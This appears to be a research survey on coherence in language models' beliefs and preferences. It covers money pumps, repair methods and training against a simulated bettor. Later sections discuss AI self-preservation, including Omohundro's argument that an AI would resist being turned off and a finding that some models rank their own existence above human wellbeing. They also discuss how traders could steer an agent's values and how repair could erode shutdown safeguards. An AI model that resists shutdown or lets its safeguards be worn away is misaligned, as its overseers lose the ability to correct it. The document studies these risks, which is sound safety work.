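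In a single conversation, the model reads its earlier answers before giving the next one, so it can take them into account. A company that serves thousands of customers in separate conversations loses this protection unless it stores the answers where the model can read them. For this reason, Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs.

Dragonevskiy traces part of the problem to how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict text by many writers. Suppose half the text about a claim comes from writers who believe it and half from writers who deny it. The believers write 80% of their text in style 1 and the rest in style 2, and the deniers do the reverse. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim an 80% chance when someone asks in style 1 and a 20% chance in style 2. A bettor can then buy a ticket that pays $1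 if the claim is true for 20 cents in style 2, sell an identical one for 80 cents in style 1, and make 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. A larger model or more text of the same kind won't help, because the model is already predicting the text as well as possible.

A user's choice to ask a question in Russian instead of English is not evidence of whether the claim is true. Dragonevskiy does agree that when a model is predicting text, it is sensible for it to use style as evidence of who is writing.

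His measurements fit this account, although they don't prove it. He asked small models the same questions in two forms, yes-or-no in Russian and true-or-false in English. By exploiting differences between the answers, a bettor could make an average of 15 cents per dollar from a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), 2 cents from one with 3 billion, and 6 cents from one with 7 billion, so the figure didn't fall steadily with size. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its answers about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers conflicted badly.

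### Do models have cyclic preferences?

Studies of language models' preferences seem at first to contradict each other. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose from small menus of investments by answering with a single letter. For example, a model might choose between an investment with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and all of the models were risk-averse.

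In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found widespread inconsistency instead. They tested seven open models on every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. One task used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a runaway car must kill one of two people. GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

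Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Chawla and colleagues used a strict standard called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half of the time, and B over C at least half of the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Any single ranking with independent random errors meets this standard. A model that chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 80% fails, because the last figure should be at least 90%. But its usual choices still follow the ranking A, B, C, so a trader who relied on them couldn't lead it round a cycle. Failing this test therefore shows that a single ranking with independent random errors can't explain the model's choices, but it doesn't show that the model is open to a money pump.

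In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, for example disloyalty or an offence against something sacred. Each model answered 12 sets of questions without reasoning first. The paper applied three tests to the same choices.

| Study | Choices | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | Investments with stated return and risk | Choices follow one ranking | Passed perfectly or almost perfectly |
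| Chawla and colleagues | People to sacrifice, jokes, city populations, half-lives of atoms | One ranking with random errors explains the frequencies | Failed by nearly every model on every task |
| Wasson and colleagues | Moral violations | Usual choices follow one ranking | Passed in 36 of 60 sets |
| Wasson and colleagues | Moral violations | At least 90% of choices on every pair follow one ranking | Passed in 8 of 60 sets |
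| Wasson and colleagues | Moral violations | A mixture of rankings explains the frequencies | Passed in 13 of 60 sets |

The 24 sets that failed the most lenient of Wasson and colleagues' tests contained real cycles, so the strictness of the tests isn't the whole explanation. Chawla and colleagues also found inconsistencies about city populations, where there is a right answer, so the reason isn't simply that money is easier to rank than morality. A more likely explanation is that the investment questions gave the models everything they needed in two numbers, which they could combine the same way every time. To answer the other questions, a model had to recall a city's population or judge for itself how much an athlete's life matters.

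The two studies that found inconsistent choices disagree about the cause. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time. In many cases, a mixture of rankings predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking did. Wasson and colleagues found that most of their sets didn't fit any mixture. Both findings can be right, because a mixture can improve predictions without explaining every choice.

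Averaging can hide the cycles. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a single moral ranking, which was almost the same for all four. But three of these models did not produce their averaged ranking in any individual set. A model could therefore pass a test that pools its answers even if a trader could exploit it on a particular day.

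Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the cycles in it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Buchanan and Foster also found that an option's position could change its value to a model, though this affected choices only when the options were nearly equal. A trader who writes the offers could exploit this without finding a three-option cycle. If a model tends to prefer whichever option comes first, the trader can list A first to sell it A and then list B first to sell it B, charging a fee each time.

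### Goldstein's argument from prediction

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that cycles follow from the way language models produce answers. A model calculates how likely each possible answer is to come next and then gives a likely one. Suppose it is unsure which of four rankings should guide its answers:

| Ranking | Chance | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
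| A, B, C | 40% | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 20% | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 20% | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 20% | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (60%) | B (60%) | C (60%) |

A language model that always gives its most likely answer will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, so a trader can drain its money by charging it for each swap around the cycle. If the model instead samples answers according to their probabilities, it will sometimes contradict itself on the same question.

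The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose A and B can't both occur, and the model considers three sets of figures, each of them coherent:

| Chance that these figures are right | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | 30% | 40% | 30% |

At these prices, the model will buy $100 tickets on A and B for $70 in total and sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts would average the figures and get a coherent 21%, 25% and 46%.

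Goldstein's argument explains well how such conflicts can arise, but it doesn't show that every language model must have them. If one set of figures has more than a 50% chance of being right, it determines the most likely answer to every question, and the answers are coherent. A model could also do the averaging before it answers. The stock forecasts also don't fit the explanation well. GPT-OSS-120B almost always repeated its answers, so it had little uncertainty about what to say, yet its answers still conflicted. Goldstein assumes that a model treats related questions consistently before it chooses an answer, which this model probably failed to do.

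He also accepts that a model may escape the problem within a single conversation. He therefore suggests that if anything here counts as an agent, it may be the conversation and not the underlying model.

Reasoning before answering also seems to help. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence in *Sparks of Rationality*, and those that reasoned first satisfied these conditions more often. But reasoning also made models more sensitive to emotional instructions. A reasoning model told to feel mild fear never gambled, however good the odds.

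### Patching the answers

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that repairs a model's forecast before the user sees it:

1. It writes a question that is logically related to the user's, such as its opposite or a paraphrase.
2. It asks the model both questions.
3. It finds the consistent probabilities that would make an arbitrageur the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers.
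4. It returns the new probability for the user's question.

The models in this study are now obsolete, but how the patch worked and failed is still informative. In more than half of the tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%.

Paleka and colleagues applied the patch to a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini. Its forecasts became more consistent on whichever check they used for the patch, and repeating the patch improved them further. But consistency on other checks and accuracy did not reliably improve.

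The patch doesn't guarantee consistency even on the check it uses. Suppose the model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. The program compares the original with its paraphrase and returns about 0.55. If a user asks the paraphrase instead, the program compares it with the next paraphrase and returns about 0.65. Each repair makes one pair of answers agree, but two users who ask the same question in different words still get answers 0.1 apart.

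Repeating the patch doesn't necessarily close the gap. If the answer to a fourth wording were 0.8, a second round would move the first two answers to about 0.60 and 0.70. In practice repetition did help, probably because real answers go up and down from one wording to the next instead of climbing steadily. But each round doubles the number of answers needed, so a forecast with four rounds can take 16 answers.

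The patch works best on pairs of opposite questions. The opposite of an opposite is the original question, so the program compares the same two answers whichever question the user asks.

The lack of improvement in accuracy is consistent with the theorem that the nearest coherent answers are always more accurate, because the theorem is about the total squared error on all the related questions, and the user asked only one of them. For example, if a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.7, the nearest coherent answers are 0.4 and 0.6.

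| Squared error | Event happens: before | Event happens: after | It doesn't happen: before | It doesn't happen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Its opposite | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The total falls by 0.02 in both cases, but if the event happens, the answer the user sees has become worse.

Across models, Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, especially on checks involving conditional probabilities. But the patch did not improve accuracy, which suggests that consistency is mostly a sign of a good forecaster and not a cause of good forecasts. A forecaster can even pass several of their checks by answering 50% to every question.

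### Moving the answers to the nearest coherent set

The simplest way to correct a model's answers without training it is to replace a group of related answers with the nearest coherent set. Dragonevskiy tried this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 206 small groups of factual claims. The share the model got right rose from 53% to 61% for claims paired with their opposites, but fell from 50% to 47% for claims paired with a reworded version.

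A correction can reduce the error and still produce more wrong answers. Suppose a claim is true, and the model gives it a probability of 55% in one wording and 35% in another. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. The total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605, as the theorem guarantees, but the model now puts the true claim below 50% in both wordings instead of one.

This method removes every inconsistency in the group of answers it covers, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who has all the related questions, such as a company publishing a set of forecasts. It can't help with a single question asked on its own, because there are no related answers to compare. It also leaves the model unchanged, so the next group of answers will need the same correction.

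### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy instead changed the model by training it against a simulated bettor. The bettor looked for the most profitable pair of bets against the model's answers, and the training penalised the model in proportion to the bettor's profit. The bettor could profit when the model's probabilities for a claim and its opposite didn't add up to 100%, or when the model gave a claim different probabilities in Russian and English. For comparison, other copies of the model trained only on factual questions.

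The first experiment removed most of the incoherence, but in half of the training runs the model became coherent but less accurate. Dragonevskiy identified two ways this happened. A model could give everything a probability of 50%, or it could give extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts. The bettor can't exploit either pattern, so the penalty couldn't prevent them.

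He therefore added an accuracy term, which penalised the squared error on claims whose truth was known. The table shows average results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions outside its training data. Profits are in cents per dollar staked.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and bettor | Facts, bettor and accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from claims and their opposites | 23.7 | 28.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
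| Profit from the two languages | 9.7 | 11.6 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Factual questions right | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Questions needing a chain of comparisons right | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

With the accuracy term, eight of ten runs met his standard for stability, and the model did about as well on the questions as one trained on facts alone. Another change may partly explain this result, since the second experiment also kept the best version of the model saved during each run. He also used a weaker penalty for the bettor's profit, but the accuracy term prevented a collapse in four runs with the original penalty as well.

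The improvement spread beyond the bets used in training. The bettor never tested chains such as "X is higher than Y, Y is higher than Z, so X is higher than Z". Training on facts alone made the model's answers on these chains less coherent, but adding the bettor and the accuracy term made them more coherent than before training. ArbitrageForecaster didn't reliably produce this kind of improvement.

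Dragonevskiy removed the bettor to test whether it was necessary, but kept the accuracy term. The profit from claims and their opposites was then 11.8 cents, less than half the figure for facts alone but still far above 0.15. The profit from the two languages was 13.7 cents, no better than with facts alone. Accuracy training therefore explains part of the improvement on claims and their opposites, but none of the improvement across languages.

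The method doesn't need someone to point out every genuine conflict. In another experiment, a small learning program took over as the bettor and chose between four real Dutch books and four fakes, seeing only the prices and simple features of the wording. It learned to put about 75% of its money on the real ones, and the model it trained became as coherent as one trained against the perfect bettor. The main results also held for a model from a different family, Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Most of what that model learned carried over to a new way of phrasing opposites. A bettor could make 0.5 cents per dollar on the new phrasing, compared with almost nothing on the phrasing used in training and 12.6 cents from an untreated copy.

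The method was less reliable at 7 billion parameters. The bettor's profit from opposites fell from 11.8 cents to zero, but the profit from the two languages fell only from 5.9 cents to 3.0. One of the four runs collapsed, getting 51% of the factual questions right, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Dragonevskiy then tried a weaker penalty for the bettor's profit and, separately, a stronger accuracy term, with two runs for each. All four runs were stable, which suggests that each size of model needs its own settings, but two runs per setting are too few to be sure.

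These are the most encouraging results for training, but the largest model is tiny by current standards, and all the questions came from templates. We don't yet know whether a bettor can find the conflicts in ordinary conversation or whether training will remove them.

Training for accuracy alone may sometimes be enough to make a model more consistent. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for correct forecasts reduced its inconsistencies on Paleka and colleagues' tests, even though consistency wasn't part of the reward.

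### Confident, wrong and coherent

A language model can be coherent and still be wrong, like the agent that was 99% sure of rain. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Dragonevskiy notes that a consistent flat-earther can't be exploited by logic alone.

Before any training, Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model had almost no measurable incoherence on the typical test question, but most of its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. He concluded that larger models seemed more coherent partly because they were more confident.

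Extreme confidence also makes a model lose more money on its remaining conflicts. If a model is certain of everything, any two answers about the same claim either agree or contradict each other completely. When they contradict, a bettor makes 50 cents per dollar, the most possible with two bets. This explains how the same model could be flawless on capital cities and allow a typical profit of more than 40 cents on mountain heights, a difference that an average over all topics would hide.

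How much incoherence matters to a decision also depends on how accurate the predictions behind it are. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that choose which data to collect next. Incoherence often changed the choice, but how much this worsened the results depended mainly on the accuracy of the program's predictions. Designers should therefore measure both coherence and accuracy, and treat incoherence as a warning that something may be wrong.

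### Repairing preferences as well as beliefs

Most of this work deals only with probabilities. Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper also addressed preferences in a 2025 paper on rectifying vulnerabilities in language models. According to Andrews, they showed that a trader can exploit conflicts among a model's probabilities or among its preferences. An agent that trades needs protection from both, because a model with perfectly coherent forecasts could still pay to trade around the three-option cycle.

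Training can do more than remove cycles from a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model (adjusted its parameters with further training) to follow a utility function. They chose several levels of risk tolerance in advance, and the model's choices matched them closely. This applies the globally coherent design to one narrow kind of decision. It requires someone to decide how much risk the model should accept, whereas a patch can stop a losing trade without that decision.

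Andrews proposes a less demanding approach, which penalises a model during training only for choices that no utility function could explain. This leaves the model's goals open, which is useful when the designer doesn't know what they should be. But as Andrews stresses, a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals, so the penalty can't replace other kinds of training.

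### A shopkeeper that kept giving discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* is an example of correction in a working business. In 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shopkeeper, which they called Claudius, was supposed to make a profit but lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling items, especially tungsten cubes, below cost.

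These losses are closer to Grace's example of the gym membership than to money pumps in the strict sense, which would have required someone to take Claudius through a cycle of trades. Claudius had reasons to make money and to please its customers, and it weighed them differently depending on how the customer asked.

After an employee questioned giving staff a discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end its discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Claudius had noticed the problem and chosen a sensible remedy, but the repair failed because it didn't follow its own decision when the next customer asked.

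Anthropic then changed the business around Claudius. Its report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes additions including customer-management software, better web search tools, and a second AI agent that acted as chief executive. According to the technology news site The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after the chief executive was added, although it struggled to exercise authority over Claudius. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on.

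These corrections lasted longer than Claudius's own, but they didn't end the discounts. Anthropic made so many changes that we can't tell from the figures how much each one helped. Anthropic thought that procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, helped more than pressure from the chief executive. A required price check is like the design that checks each trade in advance, because it applies to every sale whether or not Claudius remembers its last mistake.

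## Where does repeated repair lead, and what does that mean for AI safety?

Repeated repair removes the conflicts between an agent's preferences, but the values it ends up with can depend on which conflicts it meets first and how it resolves them. Someone who chooses which offers the agent receives can therefore steer those values. Repair can also gradually remove safeguards, such as the agent's willingness to let people shut it down, unless the designer prevents repair from changing them.

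### Steering an agent by choosing its offers

If an agent follows the crude rule of reversing the preference behind its last swap, its final ranking depends on which item it held first. A trader can therefore determine the ranking by choosing which item to give the agent as a free sample.

| Free sample | What the agent then holds | Preference it reverses | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, B, A | A over B | B, C, A |
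| B | A, C, B | B over C | C, A, B |
| C | B, A, C | C over A | A, B, C |

A company that sells A has an incentive to give the agent C, because the agent will then pay $3 in trades round the cycle and rank A first from then on.

Dropping the weakest preference prevents this when there is only one loop, but not when loops overlap. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y by $2, Y to Z by $3 and Z to X by $1. It also prefers Y to W by $3 and W to X by $4. Both loops include its preference for X over Y.

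- If a trader exploits the loop through Z first, the agent drops Z over X. When the trader moves on to the loop through W, it drops X over Y as well.
- If the trader starts with the loop through W, the agent drops X over Y. This also breaks the loop through Z, so the agent still prefers Z to X.

A trader can even reverse a preference. Suppose a purchasing program prefers supplier P to supplier Q by $2. Q's salesperson finds a third supplier, R, such that the program prefers Q to R and R to P, each by more than $2. After trading once around this loop, the program drops its weakest preference, which is for P over Q. It can then infer from the other two preferences that it should prefer Q to P, although it has learned nothing new about either supplier.

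This method cannot remove an agent's strongest preference, because that preference is never the weakest in a loop. The method also requires conflicting preferences, which a coherent agent doesn't have, though a salesperson could still mislead such an agent about the facts.

A designer who makes the agent coherent in advance may also choose a bad ranking, but can look at all the conflicts together and consult the people affected. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, adjusted a language model's preferences to match the values of a citizen assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. Coherence in advance doesn't settle whose values an AI should have, but people can at least debate the choice beforehand. With reactive repair, whoever trades with the agent may make that choice without telling anyone.

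### Does avoiding losses push an AI towards a single goal?

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that markets and natural selection put pressure only on flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI that can rewrite itself would consider every possible vulnerability and have a reason to remove them all, as long as this didn't take too many resources. He argues that it would end up maximising the expected value of a single utility function.

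The AI would then try to protect that function, because a future version with different goals might work against its present ones. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that starts burning books after a suggestion from a malicious arsonist. Protecting its goals would prevent this, but could also make the AI resist correction by its designers. Even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire more resources and to stop people from turning it off, since it couldn't play chess while off.

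Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related case for expected utility in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Arbital, 2017). The AI researcher Rohin Shah describes a further step in the argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018): a superintelligent agent could spot any inconsistency in itself that people could spot, so we should expect powerful agents to look coherent to us.

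Shah replies that we can predict almost nothing about what an agent will do from the fact that it looks coherent. We can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour, just as we can say that the taxi passenger may have wanted the whole round trip. Even a robot that only twitches on the ground perfectly maximises some utility function, yet it doesn't seek resources or resist shutdown. The fact that an AI maximises a utility function therefore doesn't make it dangerous.

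Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but argues that avoiding losses still makes some kinds of behaviour more likely. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. Similarly, an agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

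She expects the agent's preferences to end up close to where they started. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. It will then waste less, and so pursue its existing aims more effectively. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. She also doubts that there is a well-defined "right" way for an agent to correct its preferences.

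AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists roughly four conditions for an agent to reform itself:

- It can detect the conflict.
- The likely loss is large enough to matter to it.
- The loss gives it a reason to become more coherent.
- It can change its own preferences.

A designer of a reactive agent deliberately makes all four true, at least for the losses the agent detects. So such an agent does face pressure, but the pressure need not lead to a single goal. An agent that repairs cycles by deleting preferences can end up with gaps between many of its options, so its preferences may contain no cycles and still not fit any utility function.

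Shah is right that coherence alone doesn't make an AI dangerous. Grace's argument matters more for an AI that already cares about things like money or completed tasks, because removing conflicts among its preferences would make it better at getting those things.

### Why some designers want gaps and prohibitions

The shutdown problem is how to build a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Thornley explains why complete preferences make this difficult. Suppose an agent prefers doing a job well to doing it badly. If it is indifferent between doing the job badly and shutting down, it must prefer doing the job well to shutting down, so it has a reason to prevent the press. If it is instead indifferent between doing the job well and shutting down, it must prefer shutting down to doing the job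 badly, so it may have a reason to cause the press.

A preferential gap avoids both problems. Just as a slightly better apple may not settle the choice between an apple and an orange, a better job need not settle the choice between working and shutting down. The agent can care about the quality of its work without giving up anything to change the chance of a shutdown. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute failed to find a formula for such an agent in 2015, and Thornley says this was because they considered only complete preferences.

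Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend this idea to agents that do many kinds of work. Suppose an assistant gets ten points for writing an email and four for preparing a tax return. If it cares about its total points, it has a reason to persuade its user to ask for emails. Gaps between the two kinds of work would remove that reason, while letting the assistant try to do each job well. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such gaps into AI systems at scale.

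Gaps in people's preferences matter too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from their choices. Someone who has to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently each time and look irrational. A robot that is overconfident about what the person wants then has less reason to defer to them. Letting people say they can't compare the options avoids this mistake.

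Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority. The robot would obey a shutdown instruction whatever it could gain by ignoring it, and would weigh its other goals only when obeying left it a choice. This violates the continuity axiom, because no chance of finishing a task, however valuable, could make up for disobeying.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) defends absolute prohibitions more generally. If an AI concludes that killing millions of people would be best, it is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right. A ban on killing would protect people even if nobody had found the mistake. Barrington would have the AI round very small expected violations of a duty down to zero, so that everyday activities such as driving are not forbidden.

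### Would repeated repair wear the safeguards away?

Repair could quite easily remove a gap in an agent's preferences about shutdown. Suppose an agent has no preference between running until Friday with a $100 budget and shutting down on Wednesday. Someone moves its shutdown to Wednesday, then back to Friday with a budget of only $90. The agent accepts both changes because it has no preference between the options in either one, and it has lost $10 and gained nothing in return.

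The agent has no faulty preference to delete, so a repair would have to add one. To block the first change, it could come to prefer running until Friday with $100, but it would then have a reason to resist an early shutdown. To block the second, it could come to prefer shutting down on Wednesday to running until Friday with $90, but it might then try to bring about its own shutdown. Thornley's design was meant to avoid both preferences. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule avoids the loss by refusing the second change.

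An absolute priority on shutdown is more resistant to this kind of repair. As with the earlier rule that puts avoiding the worst outcome first, an agent that violates only continuity never suffers a sure loss, so if it repairs itself only after sure losses, it has no reason to change the priority. But it might spend its whole budget on tiny reductions in the chance of missing a shutdown instruction. If it also repaired habits that drain its budget, it could weaken the priority.

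Prohibitions that allow small risks are more open to exploitation, because they violate independence. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who must not kill and is pointing a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber is lined up, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many other people. If an empty chamber is lined up, pulling the trigger will only frighten her.

Ronnie may accept a 1% risk of killing Amber to prevent so many deaths, so he pulls the trigger. Yet he wouldn't pull it if he knew which chamber was lined up, because he would be certain to kill her if it was loaded and would frighten her for no reason if it was empty. Gustafsson's pump for independence suggests how to exploit this. If someone is about to show Ronnie the chamber, he will pay $1 to pull the trigger before he sees it, although he could refuse to pay, look, and pull it anyway.

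Barrington answers that agents like Ronnie don't judge actions only by their outcomes. If Ronnie looked and found the loaded chamber, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger, so the cheaper plan was never available to him. This is a good answer for an agent that counts its duties when it compares plans. But a reactive agent that tracks only money would see an avoidable loss and might trace it to the prohibition.

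Barrington suggests training two separate parts, one that proposes actions and one that vetoes those with an unacceptable risk of violating a duty. The first would learn not to propose actions that the second would veto. A designer could let repairs change only the part that proposes actions. Barrington acknowledges that an AI with prohibitions would still have a reason to look for loopholes, and every veto that hindered its goals would give it another opportunity to find one.

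So a reactive agent with these safeguards must not be able to change its gaps about shutdown, its prohibitions, its definition of a loss, or the repair rule that protects them. Exempting these from repair creates two new problems.

- If the exempt preferences form a loop, the agent has nothing it can delete and will lose money every time round. The designer therefore needs to check them for conflicts in advance, which is fairly easy if there are only a few.
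- Other preferences become easier to remove. In the worked repair of the three-option cycle, the agent dropped its $1 preference for C over A. If that preference were exempt, it would have to drop B over C, worth $3. A trader who knew what was exempt could use this to remove preferences that would otherwise have survived.

The protected parts should be exempt only from the agent's own repairs. If the designers can't change them either, any mistake in them becomes permanent, as it would in Omohundro's chess robot.

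### Is a coherent agent easier to trust?

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that we can't trust an agent unless its choices in one situation tell us something about its choices in another. This is a serious problem for reactive repair, because a repair may change the preferences that an earlier safety test measured. It may also affect choices that nobody connected with the original loss, as when the purchasing program switched suppliers. Testers would need to see every repair and repeat the relevant tests.

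But a predictable agent can still have bad goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that language models have fairly coherent preferences, which in some cases put the models' own existence above human wellbeing. A coherent agent with such preferences could pursue them steadily, while an agent with conflicting preferences might undo some of its own work. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compares unpredictable failures to industrial accidents and distinguishes them from the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

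Neither kind of failure is safe. Inconsistency may make an agent less effective at pursuing a bad goal, but a single unpredictable action can still do great harm. A consistent bad goal is easier to find by testing unless the agent hides it, but it is more dangerous if nobody finds it.

### Are more capable models more coherent?

Mazeika and colleagues reported in early 2025 that current language models have coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes. These were stated preferences, so the models did not face the consequences of their choices.

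In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start the tasks they chose. When the models chose which questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect downward trend).

Part of this trend comes from models that favour an option because of its position. If a model always chose the first option and the order was random, about a quarter of its sets of three would form cycles. Without the six models that had the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For work tasks from 44 occupations, a similar exclusion left no clear trend. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a choice that depends on position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring exploitability, but some of the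 improvement may come from models losing a simple bias rather than from their values becoming more consistent.

Ajayi and colleagues used a harder test and found no such trend. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. Making a statement more attractive should never make a model choose it less often. If a model prefers A to B and an improved A to the original, but prefers B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle. The table shows how often models passed this test across all seven versions.

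| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

The models recognised the better version about 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly, so most of the failures don't come from confusion about the order. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

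The test is strict, because one different answer out of 20 can be enough to fail. But a model can also pass by ignoring the improvements, since a constant choice rate never falls. Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning, yet its average choice rate hardly rose between the worst and best versions. The results are good evidence that earlier tests missed some conflicts, but they don't rank the models reliably.

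Hägele and colleagues measured the consistency of mistakes instead of preferences. They divided each model's error into a part it repeats and a part that varies between attempts. Suppose a small model has a repeated error of 0.30 and a varying error of 0.10, while a larger model has 0.05 of each. The larger model has much less total error, but the varying share is 50% instead of 25%. In one family of models, this share fell with size on easy questions but tended to stay the same or rise on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

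The varying share also rose when models reasoned for longer. This does not necessarily conflict with the benefit of reasoning for GPT-5.4, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly compared shorter and longer reasoning in models that were already reasoning. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the models' errors became somewhat more consistent.

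None of these experiments let a model lose something because its preferences conflicted and then revise them. Any trend they found came from how developers built and trained the models, so it doesn't show where reactive repair leads. To test that, researchers could put identical copies of a model through the same losing trades in different orders, let each copy repair its preferences after every loss, and compare their final preferences.
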